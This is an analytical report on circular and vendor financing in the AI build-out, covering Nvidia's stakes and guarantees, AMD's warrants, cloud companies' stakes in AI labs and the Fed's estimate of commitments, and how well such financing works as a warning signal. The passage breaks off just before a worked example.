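# Circular financing in AI infrastructure and what it predicts about investment, AI progress and safety spending

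## What is circular financing, and what would make it a useful forecasting signal?

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that spends the money, directly or through others, on the supplier's own products. It is a form of vendor financing, an older practice in which sellers lend to their buyers or otherwise fund them, as car makers do. In artificial intelligence (AI), the suppliers are chipmakers and cloud companies, and the customers are mostly companies that build AI models. For example, in September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed in turn to fill its new data centers with Nvidia's chips. Noah Smith's *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025) discusses this much-criticized agreement.

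The sums are large enough to matter to whole economies. The five largest cloud companies are on course for more than a trillion dollars of AI-related capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) over 2025 and 2026, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent also financed their customers before the crash of 2000 to 2002, so many observers treat the AI deals as a warning. Whether the deals are a warning depends on how they work and what they are supposed to warn of.

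### The chain and its contracts

Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to cloud companies, which install them in data centers and rent out the computing power. The largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers. Smaller ones that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Both rent computing power to AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train large models and sell access to them to people and businesses. These users' purchases count as end demand if the money did not come from a supplier in the chain.

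*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that the data center is the cloud company's product, probably the lab's largest cost, and the chipmaker's main source of orders. Roles also overlap, since Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and supply it with computing power.

Payments pass up the supply chain from users to chipmakers. In circular financing, some of that money goes back down the chain, and the terms of the contract determine who loses if demand is lower than expected. In the simplest arrangement, an equity stake, the supplier buys shares in the customer, with no date for repayment. With a vendor loan, the customer owes a fixed sum, and the supplier may be able to seize the goods if it isn't repaid. A guarantee, or backstop, is a promise to pay another company's rent or debt if that company does not, so the guarantor pays nothing unless the company fails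 to pay. A residual value guarantee is a promise that an asset, such as a batch of chips, will be worth at least a stated sum at a later date. In some deals the customer instead acquires shares in the supplier, as OpenAI arranged to do with AMD while buying its chips. People call this "circular" too, which Smith takes as a sign that they use the word loosely.

Customers also make commitments through take-or-pay contracts, which oblige them to pay for agreed capacity whether or not they use it. Lenders like these contracts because they can lend against the expected payments. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a common version in which a separate company, often a joint venture, borrows to build a data center, while a hyperscaler holds a minority stake, signs a long lease and perhaps adds a guarantee. Most of the debt then stays out of the hyperscaler's accounts. The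 lease is an off-balance-sheet commitment, a future obligation that accounting rules do not currently count as debt. It becomes part of a circle when a supplier backs it financially. The lease is not circular in itself, since the money may come from an insurer or a private credit fund with nothing to sell.

### One loop in numbers

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab. The lab pays the whole sum to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company spends $6 billion on the chipmaker's chips. Suppose too that the chips cost $2 billion to make, and ignore taxes and overheads. The chipmaker's position, in billions of dollars relative to where it started, is then:

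| | Cash | Value of lab shares | Total assets | Revenue to date | Profit to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After buying the shares | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After selling the chips | −6 | 10 | +4 | 6 | +4 |
| If the shares then lose half their value | −6 | 5 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| If the shares become worthless | −6 | 0 | −6 | 6 | −6 |

The chips are real, the cloud company owns them and the lab has used the computing power. On net, though, the chipmaker has given up $6 billion in cash for shares that it carries at $10 billion. Its $4 billion profit is the difference, so the profit is only as reliable as the lab's valuation.

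If the chipmaker would otherwise have made no sale, the shares can fall by 40% before it is worse off than if it had stayed out. If the lab could have raised the $10 billion elsewhere, the chipmaker would have earned its $4 billion anyway, so any fall in the shares is a loss. An outsider usually can't tell which case applies. Revenue is $6 billion in every row. A write-down of the shares appears as an investment loss, often years after the sale, so someone who watches only sales growth will miss it. Smith adds that when a customer fails, the supplier loses future orders as well as its stake.

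The other $4 billion doesn't return to the chipmaker, because the cloud company spends it on electricity, buildings and wages or keeps it as profit. Chod, Lyandres and Yang (2017), in *Trade Credit and Supplier Competition*, analyze a similar problem in ordinary commerce. When one supplier gives credit to a retailer that is short of cash, the retailer can buy more from its other suppliers, who benefit from credit they didn't provide. By the same logic, a chipmaker with most of the market has more reason to finance customers than one with a small share, since more of the money returns to it.

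Real loops also take years, which the table doesn't show. The cloud company must buy the chips before it can rent them out, often with borrowed money, while the lab pays in instalments. The chipmaker therefore books its sale long before anyone knows whether the lab can keep paying.

### Why a sound supplier might do it

Michael Brennan, Vojislav Maksimovic and Josef Zechner offered a well-known explanation in "Vendor Financing" (1988). Murfin and Pratt, in *Captive Finance and the Coase Conjecture*, describe it as a theory of price discrimination, in which financing lets a seller effectively charge poorer customers less. The chips above cost the chipmaker $2 billion and sell for $6 billion, so a customer that can afford only $5 billion would still bring in $3 billion in profit. But if the chipmaker cut its price to $5 billion, every hyperscaler would want the same price. A cheap loan that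 saves the poorer customer $1 billion makes the sale without changing the list price.

Petersen and Rajan (1996), in *Trade Credit*, collect this and several other reasons why firms lend to their customers when banks exist to do so:

- A supplier sees the size and timing of a customer's orders, and so may notice trouble sooner and more cheaply than a bank would.
- It can threaten to stop deliveries, which hurts a customer with few alternative sources.
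- It can resell seized goods through its existing sales network.
- It expects profit from future sales, which gives it an "implicit equity stake" in the customer's survival.

Their evidence comes from a survey of 3,404 small American businesses. Firms relied more on supplier credit when banks would not lend to them, and firms with better access to banks gave more credit to their own customers, in effect passing bank money along. In *Trade credit* (2006), Cuñat studies British firms and treats suppliers partly as insurers, who keep a valued customer in business through a temporary cash shortage and charge for it through high implicit interest rates.

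Smith makes much the same argument about AI. When he wrote in October 2025, Nvidia's market value was about nine times OpenAI's valuation, and Nvidia could raise money far more cheaply. Four customers had provided more than half of Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter, so helping OpenAI grow would also make Nvidia less dependent on them.

It is less clear how much of the theory carries over. Petersen and Rajan studied small firms' bills, which are typically due within weeks, rather than $10 billion share purchases. Chips fit part of the theory, since they have few good substitutes and the buyer does not transform them, which makes resale easier. But in the loop above, the cloud company owns the chips, and a shareholder in the lab cannot seize anything. The supplier's advantage in repossession therefore applies to loans and leases and hardly at all to equity. It may also fail when suppliers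 need it most. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models a bust in which indebted firms rush to sell specialized AI hardware and drive down its price.

### What the practice can hide

The worry predates AI. In the telecom era, the magazine CFO asked of equipment makers, "If they must finance sales, how strong is their underlying business?" The question is hard to answer from a supplier's accounts because, in the loop, its chip revenue is $6 billion whether users pay the lab $20 billion a year or nothing. Supplier money can substitute for demand from end users for as long as the supplier keeps providing it.

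Smith distinguishes this from round-tripping, in which two companies buy things they don't much need from each other so that both can report higher sales. Round-tripping is fraud when the companies collude in secret. He thinks the AI deals look more like ordinary vendor finance, because the labs need chips for their business and revenue flows only one way. He also notes that Nvidia's share price did not visibly jump after the OpenAI announcement. This is weak evidence that investors had not mistaken the deal for new demand, since it comes from a single announcement. His argument seems to rule out sham sales, but it leaves open whether users will eventually pay enough to cover the cost of the chips.

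Investors ordinarily want a young company to spend less on computing, but this incentive is weaker when the investor also sells the computing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) overstates the effect when it argues that this discipline "disappears entirely". In the loop, each extra dollar that the lab spends brings the chipmaker 40 cents of profit, so a chipmaker that pays for waste still loses 60 cents of each dollar. The incentive is weaker still for a supplier with higher margins or a larger share of the spending.

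### What a forecaster needs from a signal

None of this shows how likely a bad outcome is. Rungcharoenkitkul's model, calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, implies that debt and circular financing make a bust more likely. The model gives forecasters a useful mechanism, but they also need a track record.

Economists who study banking crises have worked out what a warning signal's track record should contain: a named outcome, a deadline, the hit rate (the share of bad outcomes that the signal preceded) and the false-alarm rate (the share of calm periods in which it went off). In *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann tested several measures, including how far a country's ratio of credit to GDP had risen above its long-run trend. A gap of at least nine percentage points appeared within the three years before 80% of the 30 crises in their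 data. Their figures imply that it also appeared in about a fifth of the periods when no crisis followed.

It is tempting to read an 80% hit rate as an 80% chance of a crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues warn against this, and put the chance of a crisis after their indicators cross their thresholds at around 50%, as a rule of thumb. The missing ingredient is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs across all comparable cases, including those that ended well. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The chance of a bust once the signal has appeared is then

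*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose that 40 of 100 investment booms end in a bust. If suppliers finance their customers in 80% of the booms that end in a bust (the hit rate) and 20% of those that don't (the false-alarm rate), the signal appears in 32 busts and 12 other booms. The chance of a bust given the signal is then 32 in 44, or 73%. If suppliers instead finance their customers in 80% of all booms, the signal appears in 32 busts and 48 other booms, and the chance is 40%, the same as it was without the signal. A list of busts that featured vendor financing can establish the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate. BIS's list of precedents for the AI boom (canals, railways, the late 1920s and the dotcom years) has this limitation, since every boom on it ended in a reversal.

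A useful signal also needs the right lead time. A warning one month before a bust is of little use to anyone building a data center, and one ten years before is hard to tell from a false alarm. Aldasoro and colleagues allow three years, so a warning based on Nvidia's September 2025 agreement would count as correct if a bust started by September 2028. They also want signals to persist as the crisis approaches. Property prices fail this test because they often weaken beforehand. Circular financing could plausibly fail it as well, if suppliers become cautious and reduce their financing before spending falls.

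A more basic difficulty is measuring circular financing. BIS says companies disclose the terms of these deals poorly. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sorts the reported sums into signed or filed contracts, announced agreements, letters of intent and analysts' totals, and stresses that these carry very different legal and economic weight. Definitions also differ. Zhang (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, calculates that 55.2% of incoming investment in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms, but this measures ownership, not how much of the money returned to the investor as orders.

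Finally, the signal has to add information that public market prices don't already provide. In January 2026, BIS's *Financing the AI boom* observed that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets implied about AI firms, and by June the extra interest that lenders demanded from some of these firms had begun to rise. If circular deals worry lenders, bond prices may already reflect the risk.

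### Three outcomes to forecast

People who call circular financing a bad sign often don't say what it is a sign of. They could mean an investment bust, slower growth in AI capabilities, less money for AI safety, or something else.

A financial signal can predict one outcome but not a closely related one. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) studied industries whose share prices had risen sharply. Such a rise made a crash much more likely but did not predict unusually low returns on average. An investor who sold after every sharp rise would have avoided some crashes but missed enough further gains to cancel out the benefit.

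An investment bust is a sharp, lasting fall in investment after a boom. A fall in share prices alone does not qualify, since companies with full order books and cash can keep building through it. AI capabilities are less directly tied to financing. They depend heavily on effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, and a bust would not remove the chips already installed or the knowledge researchers had gained. Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power used to make AI systems safe or to test whether they are. Some of it comes from the labs' own budgets and some from outside donors. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares could have less to give after a market crash, even if every planned data center were built.

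## Who is financing whom in the AI build-out, and on what terms?

Nvidia has invested more in its customers than any other chipmaker, and as a listed company it must publish some of the terms. Its August quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026), which covers the three months to July 26, is the fullest public record of how these deals work. For most other deals, outsiders have only press releases and journalists' accounts of private contracts.

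### Nvidia's shareholdings

Nvidia's stakes in other companies grew from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July. Both totals include listed shares and private holdings but exclude about $5 billion of listed shares under long lock-ups, which Nvidia records under other assets. Over those six months, Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares and sold $7.2 billion. Rising valuations account for nearly all the rest of the growth, about $24 billion.

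Those gains made up 17% of Nvidia's pre-tax profit for the half-year, but they fell from $15.9 billion in the first quarter of its financial year to $7.8 billion in the second. In the third quarter, which ended on October 25, they were $1.8 billion after a $1 billion loss on private holdings, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Nvidia would find it hard to sell the stakes quickly. In July, $36.9 billion of its $47.7 billion in listed companies was under short-term lock-ups, which bar a shareholder from selling. The private shares have no ready market. Nvidia values them at what it paid and adjusts that figure when it observes a comparable transaction, such as a new funding round.

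Only part of the $93.9 billion is circular financing. Nvidia describes its recent targets as "frontier labs, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies", and some of its money goes to its own suppliers. The balance sheet doesn't separate customers from other companies, so the total is best read as an upper limit on Nvidia's equity in its customers.

Nvidia has continued to buy shares in other companies. Osmonbekov reports that it spent $58.1 billion on them in the nine months to October 25, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier and almost as much as it spent buying back its own shares. In July it had promised a further $25 billion of equity investments, subject to certain conditions, with $18 billion scheduled for the six months to January 2027.

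### From a letter of intent to a guarantee for OpenAI

The September 2025 agreement between Nvidia and OpenAI was a letter of intent. Nvidia would invest the $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI brought each of ten gigawatts of computing capacity (measured by the electrical power the equipment draws) into service. Neither company was bound until they signed definitive contracts. In February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment". Later that month OpenAI announced a funding round in which Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion, alongside $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank and up to $50 billion from Amazon.

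In July, reports that Nvidia would guarantee some of OpenAI's data center obligations took roughly $250 billion off Nvidia's market value, according to Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial, quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. The reports also pushed the price of a five-year credit default swap, which insures lenders against a default by Nvidia, from 40 to 82 basis points. At that price, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt costs $82,000 a year, up from $40,000. Nvidia is still priced as a fairly safe borrower, but this reaction is much clearer than the one Smith looked for in its share price after the letter of intent.

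Nvidia signed the guarantees in August. They support OpenAI's leases at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which belongs to SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank. Nvidia gives these terms:

- The guarantees cover defined parts of the rent and power bills for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, up to a total of $105 billion.
- Nvidia pays only after certain defaults by the tenant, an affiliate of OpenAI.
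- Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins. The amounts rise as SB Energy completes nine construction phases, the first of which Nvidia expects in its 2029 financial year (roughly calendar 2028), and then fall over each phase's 20-year lease.
- The guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.
- With limited exceptions, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment. Nvidia can also choose to support about 3.8 gigawatts more.

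The $105 billion is a maximum, and very little of it is likely to be at risk before 2028. For scale, Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The clause about OpenAI's credit rating shows that the landlord benefits from having a stronger company back its tenant's rent.

The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* calls the contract a residual value guarantee, whereas Nvidia's summary ties payment to the tenant's default. A pure residual value guarantee could cost Nvidia money even if OpenAI paid every bill.

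The letter of intent and the guarantee have similar headline sums but different terms. Under the letter, Nvidia would have given OpenAI cash in exchange for shares, so it would have gained if OpenAI became more valuable. The guarantee gives OpenAI no cash. It makes the buildings easier to finance but doesn't cover the chips that will fill them. In return, Nvidia gets the exclusive right to supply those chips.

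### Promises to neoclouds

Lenders want a neocloud to have a customer before they finance its chips. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy, until April 2032, any data center capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion.

Nvidia now has related agreements with several neoclouds. The neocloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia commits to rent computing power from it. If another customer offers a better rate, the neocloud can rent to that customer instead, which reduces what Nvidia owes. In some cases Nvidia also receives a share of the revenue. In effect, the neocloud keeps most of the benefit when rental prices are high, and Nvidia bears part of the loss when they are low. These commitments totaled $36 billion in July and, according to Osmonbekov, $32 billion in October. None of the $36 billion was due before Nvidia's 2028 financial year,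 which begins in early 2027.

Nvidia also signs some data center leases itself. As of July, it had committed to $20 billion of them, each lasting about fifteen years. It expects to pass them on to other companies before or after they begin, but it owes the rent on any that nobody takes over.

In a third form of support, Nvidia guarantees a neocloud's own lease. In July its exposure on these guarantees was $3.5 billion, and the neoclouds had placed $712 million in escrow against it. Osmonbekov puts Nvidia's guarantees of all kinds at $118 billion in October. Subtracting the Ohio campus leaves $13 billion, so the smaller guarantees seem to have almost quadrupled in three months.

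Google has used the same device to help a customer other than its own cloud arm. In August 2025 it backed about $3.2 billion of the neocloud Fluidstack's lease obligations to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner converting sites in New York into AI data centers. Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for a stake of about 14% in TeraWulf. It can profit from these if the project goes well, but it must pay TeraWulf if Fluidstack defaults.

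Nvidia helps its financially stronger customers in a simpler way, by letting them pay later. It normally expects payment soon after delivery, but it gives some investment-grade buyers between 90 days and a year when they are building large data centers. In July its customers owed it $63.1 billion, equal to about 60 days of sales, and five of them owed 70% of that.

*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in October. Most of that probably isn't customer financing. In July the largest item was $279 billion for memory, manufacturing capacity and other supplies for Nvidia's own products. The items that could support customers came to about $190 billion at most: $25 billion of promised equity, $36 billion of neocloud agreements, $20 billion of leases for others and $108.5 billion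 of guarantees. A further $29 billion is harder to classify because Nvidia will pay it to cloud companies for computing power that its own researchers use, but those companies may also be buying its chips.

### Cloud companies that own part of the labs

According to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon committed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion of new equity in Anthropic, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. It provided $5 billion upfront, and the other $20 billion depends on milestones. Anthropic in turn committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business, which will provide up to five gigawatts of capacity using Amazon's own chips.

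Even if Amazon pays the full $25 billion and Anthropic spends all of it with Amazon, the new investment covers at most a quarter of the promised spending, and the upfront money covers less than a twentieth. Anthropic has to get the remaining three quarters or more from customers or other investors. Amazon could lose its investment if Anthropic's value collapsed, but it probably has more at risk in the capacity it builds to meet Anthropic's expected orders.

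Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic by early 2025, and it designs its AI chips with the chipmaker Broadcom. InterCapital reports that the two companies will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of those chips from 2027 to 2031. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a related plan to raise roughly $36 billion of debt, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. A special-purpose company would buy Google's chips with the money and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would support the chips' residual value for the senior lenders, who are repaid first, while holders of $4.5 billion of junior notes would have less protection. As of early June 2026, the deal had been reported, but there was no public confirmation that it had closed.

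Microsoft's position in OpenAI is older and larger. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, a stake then worth around $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft includes a share of OpenAI's losses in its own results each quarter, which reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the three months to September 2025. Nvidia accounts for most of its stakes differently, and its profits have so far risen with its customers' valuations, even when those customers were losing money.

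In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. In the same deal, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. This is close to the three-company loop in the worked example above, except that the cloud company is also an investor.

### AMD's shares for OpenAI

AMD competes with Nvidia in AI chips but has far less cash to invest. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. The warrants vest (become usable) in stages as OpenAI's purchases grow from one gigawatt of AMD chips to six. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

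AMD pays no cash, and OpenAI receives nothing unless it buys chips. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company. At $600 a share, the full package would be worth $96 billion to OpenAI, which could sell the shares to help pay for the chips. The warrants therefore work like a discount that rises and falls with AMD's share price.

In February 2026 AMD offered a similar package to Meta, which had ample cash. That suggests AMD was using the warrants at least partly to win business from Nvidia, not only to help a customer that couldn't otherwise pay.

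### Oracle and SoftBank

Oracle carries risk for OpenAI mainly as a supplier. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Oracle has to build or lease the data centers and fill them with chips before OpenAI pays most of that money, and it has borrowed heavily to do so. OpenAI is effectively relying on Oracle's credit, though neither company's accounts show a loan between them.

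SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI and then joined the February 2026 round. It also backs SB Energy, which will collect rent from OpenAI in Ohio. Some of the money SoftBank invests in OpenAI could therefore go to SB Energy as rent. Nvidia has promised to cover part of that rent if OpenAI defaults.

The table compares the main designs by what must happen before the supplier pays and who takes the first loss if the customer does worse than expected.

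| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Who takes the first loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's $100 billion for OpenAI | Each gigawatt in service | Nvidia, as shareholder | Letter of intent; superseded in practice |
| Nvidia's Ohio guarantees, up to $105 billion | Certain defaults by OpenAI's affiliate | Nvidia, within limits | Signed |
| Nvidia's neocloud agreements, $32 billion | Capacity that others don't rent | Nvidia, up to the agreed minimum | Signed |
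| Google's backing for Fluidstack, about $3.2 billion | Default on the lease | Google, up to the cap | Signed |
| Amazon's new equity in Anthropic, up to $25 billion | $5 billion upfront; milestones for the rest | Amazon, as shareholder | Agreed; mostly conditional |
| Broadcom's support for leased Google chips | Chips worth less than promised | Junior lenders, then probably Broadcom | Reported |
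| AMD's warrants for OpenAI | Chip purchases and AMD's share price | AMD's shareholders, through dilution | Signed |

Alongside its August results, Nvidia (2026) announced plans to raise more than $500 billion of outside money through financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock and others. The platforms were still "subject to definitive agreements", so they were not yet binding, like the letter of intent and unlike the Ohio guarantees. The parties had yet to sign the contracts that will determine who absorbs the first losses.

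### What the labs have promised to pay

The labs have also made commitments to their suppliers, and these are larger than any of the sums above. Anthropic's are somewhat better documented because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion of computing power that it largely cannot cancel. Readers of the public registration statement (S-1) that Anthropic filed on October 26 have arrived at different totals. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, puts the commitments at about $800 billion, while The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an AI-assisted article, counts about $637 billion of compute agreements.

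Part of the gap may come from contracts that one side can end early. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which InterCapital counts as up to $45 billion. But PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, notes that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. On that reading, Anthropic's firm commitment at any time is only about $3.75 billion, though PitchBook estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The exit clause is also a risk for Anthropic, because SpaceX can use it too and owns xAI, one of Anthropic's direct competitors.

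The Culled Criterion puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, or $32.6 billion at an annual rate. The $518 billion of mostly firm commitments would equal about 16 years of revenue at that rate, and $800 billion about 25 years. These ratios look alarming partly because they compare one year's revenue with many years' bills. The Amazon commitment alone runs for ten years, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025. If revenue kept growing at even a small fraction of that pace, the bills would become manageable fairly soon, but they would remain unmanageable if growth stopped.

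Anthropic's reported losses are a poor measure of its ability to pay its bills. It lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because of convertible notes. These are debts that can turn into shares, so their cost on paper rises with the company's value. Over the same period, its operations brought in more cash than they used, and Parekh finds that its quarterly revenue now exceeds its computing costs.

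The more serious weakness is that Anthropic must keep paying for computing power while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A fall in sales would therefore quickly reduce its margins.

OpenAI has published less, and its totals have changed a lot. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That was about 70 times its annualized revenue, which he expected to pass $20 billion by the end of that year. A few months later OpenAI was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the $1.4 trillion was never firmly committed. It probably included early plans, such as the ten gigawatts in the Nvidia letter.

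### How the companies defend the deals

Nvidia's main defence is that it finances real demand and chooses carefully. Fortune (2026) quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, as telling investors in August that returns would be excellent and "our risk is limited". Her reasons were that AI labs would account for only about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year, and that its equipment is "fungible and durable", so another customer could use it if one partner cut back. In November she said that deciding which customers' data centers to finance took "a lot of work", including a close look at each company's strength and plans.

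Nvidia also argues that its customers have become more varied. Huang said in August that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", and that there were now many. Estrada (2026) called the company's results the toughest rebuttal yet to people who see a bubble. Estrada also reported that Nvidia expects customers other than hyperscalers to provide about half of its data center sales. Those customers provided 45% in the quarter to July, or $40.3 billion of $89.0 billion.

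This is good evidence that Nvidia no longer depends on one buyer. It is weaker evidence against circular financing, because the non-hyperscaler customers include neoclouds, which are among those Nvidia supports most. The half includes both sales to industrial companies spending their own money and sales to neoclouds with minimum-rent promises.

The point about reusable equipment is stronger for most of these contracts. Nvidia's neocloud agreements cost it little as long as somebody wants the capacity, and a well-placed data center in Ohio could probably attract another tenant if only OpenAI got into trouble. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research whom Osmonbekov interviewed, accepts that Nvidia's cash flow lets it afford its investments. He worries that a general slowdown in AI spending would leave Nvidia "double exposed", because the losses of orders and of stakes that Smith described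 would come from many customers at once. Spare capacity would also be hardest to rent out then, so the guarantees and minimum-rent promises would add a third exposure.

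## How much AI spending depends on money from suppliers?

Suppliers' cash appears to pay for a fairly small share of AI spending. Suppliers' announced investments would cover about 13% of the computing power OpenAI plans to buy by 2030, and about 9% of what Anthropic has to pay for by then. A larger share depends on revenue the labs haven't earned yet. Suppliers' guarantees also make some purchases possible without costing the suppliers any cash at first. Neither of the two much larger figures often cited in discussions of circular financing, 55% and $3 trillion, measures how much of AI spending suppliers pay for.

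### How much AI firms invest in each other

The 55% comes from Zhang's bulletin for BIS. The bulletin draws on 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI firms between 2021 and 2025, according to Jason Lee (2026), writing for the Korean site Prism Agenda. These are probably the same firms as in *The geography of AI firms* (2026), a BIS working paper that covers the same number of companies, in 32 economies. That dataset covers the whole supply chain, from computing hardware and cloud services to data tools, models and applications, so an "AI firm" can be a chipmaker or a cloud company as well as a lab.

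Zhang counts acquisitions, share purchases and joint ventures, and treats an investment between two AI firms as circular if the firms also have a supply relationship. The main results are:

- AI firms put 28.7% of their investment, by value, into other AI firms.
- Other AI firms supplied 55.2% of the investment that AI firms received.
- Among deals between two AI firms, 16.1% also involved a supply relationship.
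- Those deals made up 46.4% of the value.

Judging by the last two figures, the circular deals were on average about four and a half times as large as the others. Circular deals are a minority of investments between AI firms but account for nearly half of the money, so a count of deals would understate their importance. The money is also concentrated in a few relationships, so the failure of one large customer could matter more than the failure of dozens of start-ups.

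Multiplying 55.2% by 46.4% gives a better estimate of circular investment than the headline figure. If both percentages describe the same pool of money, about 26% of investment in AI firms came from an AI firm that was also a supplier or customer. This probably still overstates how much suppliers funded their customers, because some of the investors were presumably customers buying into their suppliers, as Nvidia does. Also, when one company acquires another, the money normally goes to the previous owners, who can spend it on anything.

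The 26% figure is also based on Zhang's data, which end before 2026, when Amazon and Nvidia promised OpenAI up to $80 billion in a single funding round. The data also exclude leases and guarantees, and Zhang warns that commitments such as residual value guarantees may become visible only in a downturn. The figure for 2026 could be well above or below 26%, and it would still cover investment, which is only one of the ways companies pay for computing power.

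### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve tried to count the commitments that Zhang's data omit. A new section of its *Financial Stability Report*, "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", covered Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. In *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the Fed found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees.

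These companies' ordinary debt should pass $800 billion by the end of the year. Their other commitments have grown faster, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). But the Fed cautions that the two totals are "not directly comparable", partly because it counts future payments on the commitments at face value. A lease costing $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, although at 6% interest a company would need about $11.5 billion today to cover the rent.

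The Fed did not publish a full breakdown. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' own filings, using the date nearest to June 30:

| Commitment | Fed's figure | Rebuilt from filings | Whom the companies have promised to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | Over $1 trillion | $1.14 trillion | Mostly data center landlords |
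| Purchase and supply contracts | Over $2 trillion, including guarantees | $1.93 trillion | Their own suppliers |
| Guarantees for other companies | Included above | $115 billion | Landlords and lenders, if another company can't pay |

Guarantees make up about 4% of the rebuilt total of $3.18 trillion. The 4% excludes Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which Nvidia signed in August, after the dates of these filings. Including that guarantee at its maximum of $105 billion raises the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7%.

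Cape Fear Advisors is a small firm that prepares its work with an AI model, but its reconstruction looks reasonably sound. The firm's total is within about 4% of the roughly $3.07 trillion it reads from the Fed's chart. The largest difference is in leases, where the chart shows about $1 trillion. It is also unclear which contracts the Fed included in its second group. Neither uncertainty is large enough to make guarantees a major part of the total.

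Even 4% may overstate suppliers' support for customers, because the guarantees include $28 billion from Meta, apparently for the future value of a Louisiana campus where Meta itself is the tenant. Without Meta, the share is just under 3%, or about 6% if the Ohio guarantee is included.

Most of the $3 trillion is money the companies have promised to pay their suppliers, whereas in circular financing suppliers fund their customers. Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase contracts includes energy and content, and Nvidia's $279 billion is for supplies and manufacturing capacity. The total also combines different stages of one supply chain. It includes both Nvidia's order for memory and a cloud company's lease on the building that will house the finished chips, although the same end users may eventually have to pay for both.

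Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports an even larger figure from the European Central Bank (ECB) of more than $4 trillion. The two figures may cover different companies or types of contract, so the difference between $3 trillion and $4 trillion isn't evidence of growth.

The Fed's figure is still useful for its intended purpose of estimating how much the largest companies might have to pay in a downturn. They could owe most of these sums even if AI revenue disappointed. Estimating how much demand suppliers are paying for requires a different measure.

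### Supplier money and money not yet earned

Suppose a lab spends $20 billion on computing power in a year. It pays $8 billion of this from customers' payments, $4 billion from suppliers' investments and $8 billion from other investors. Two measures describe its position:

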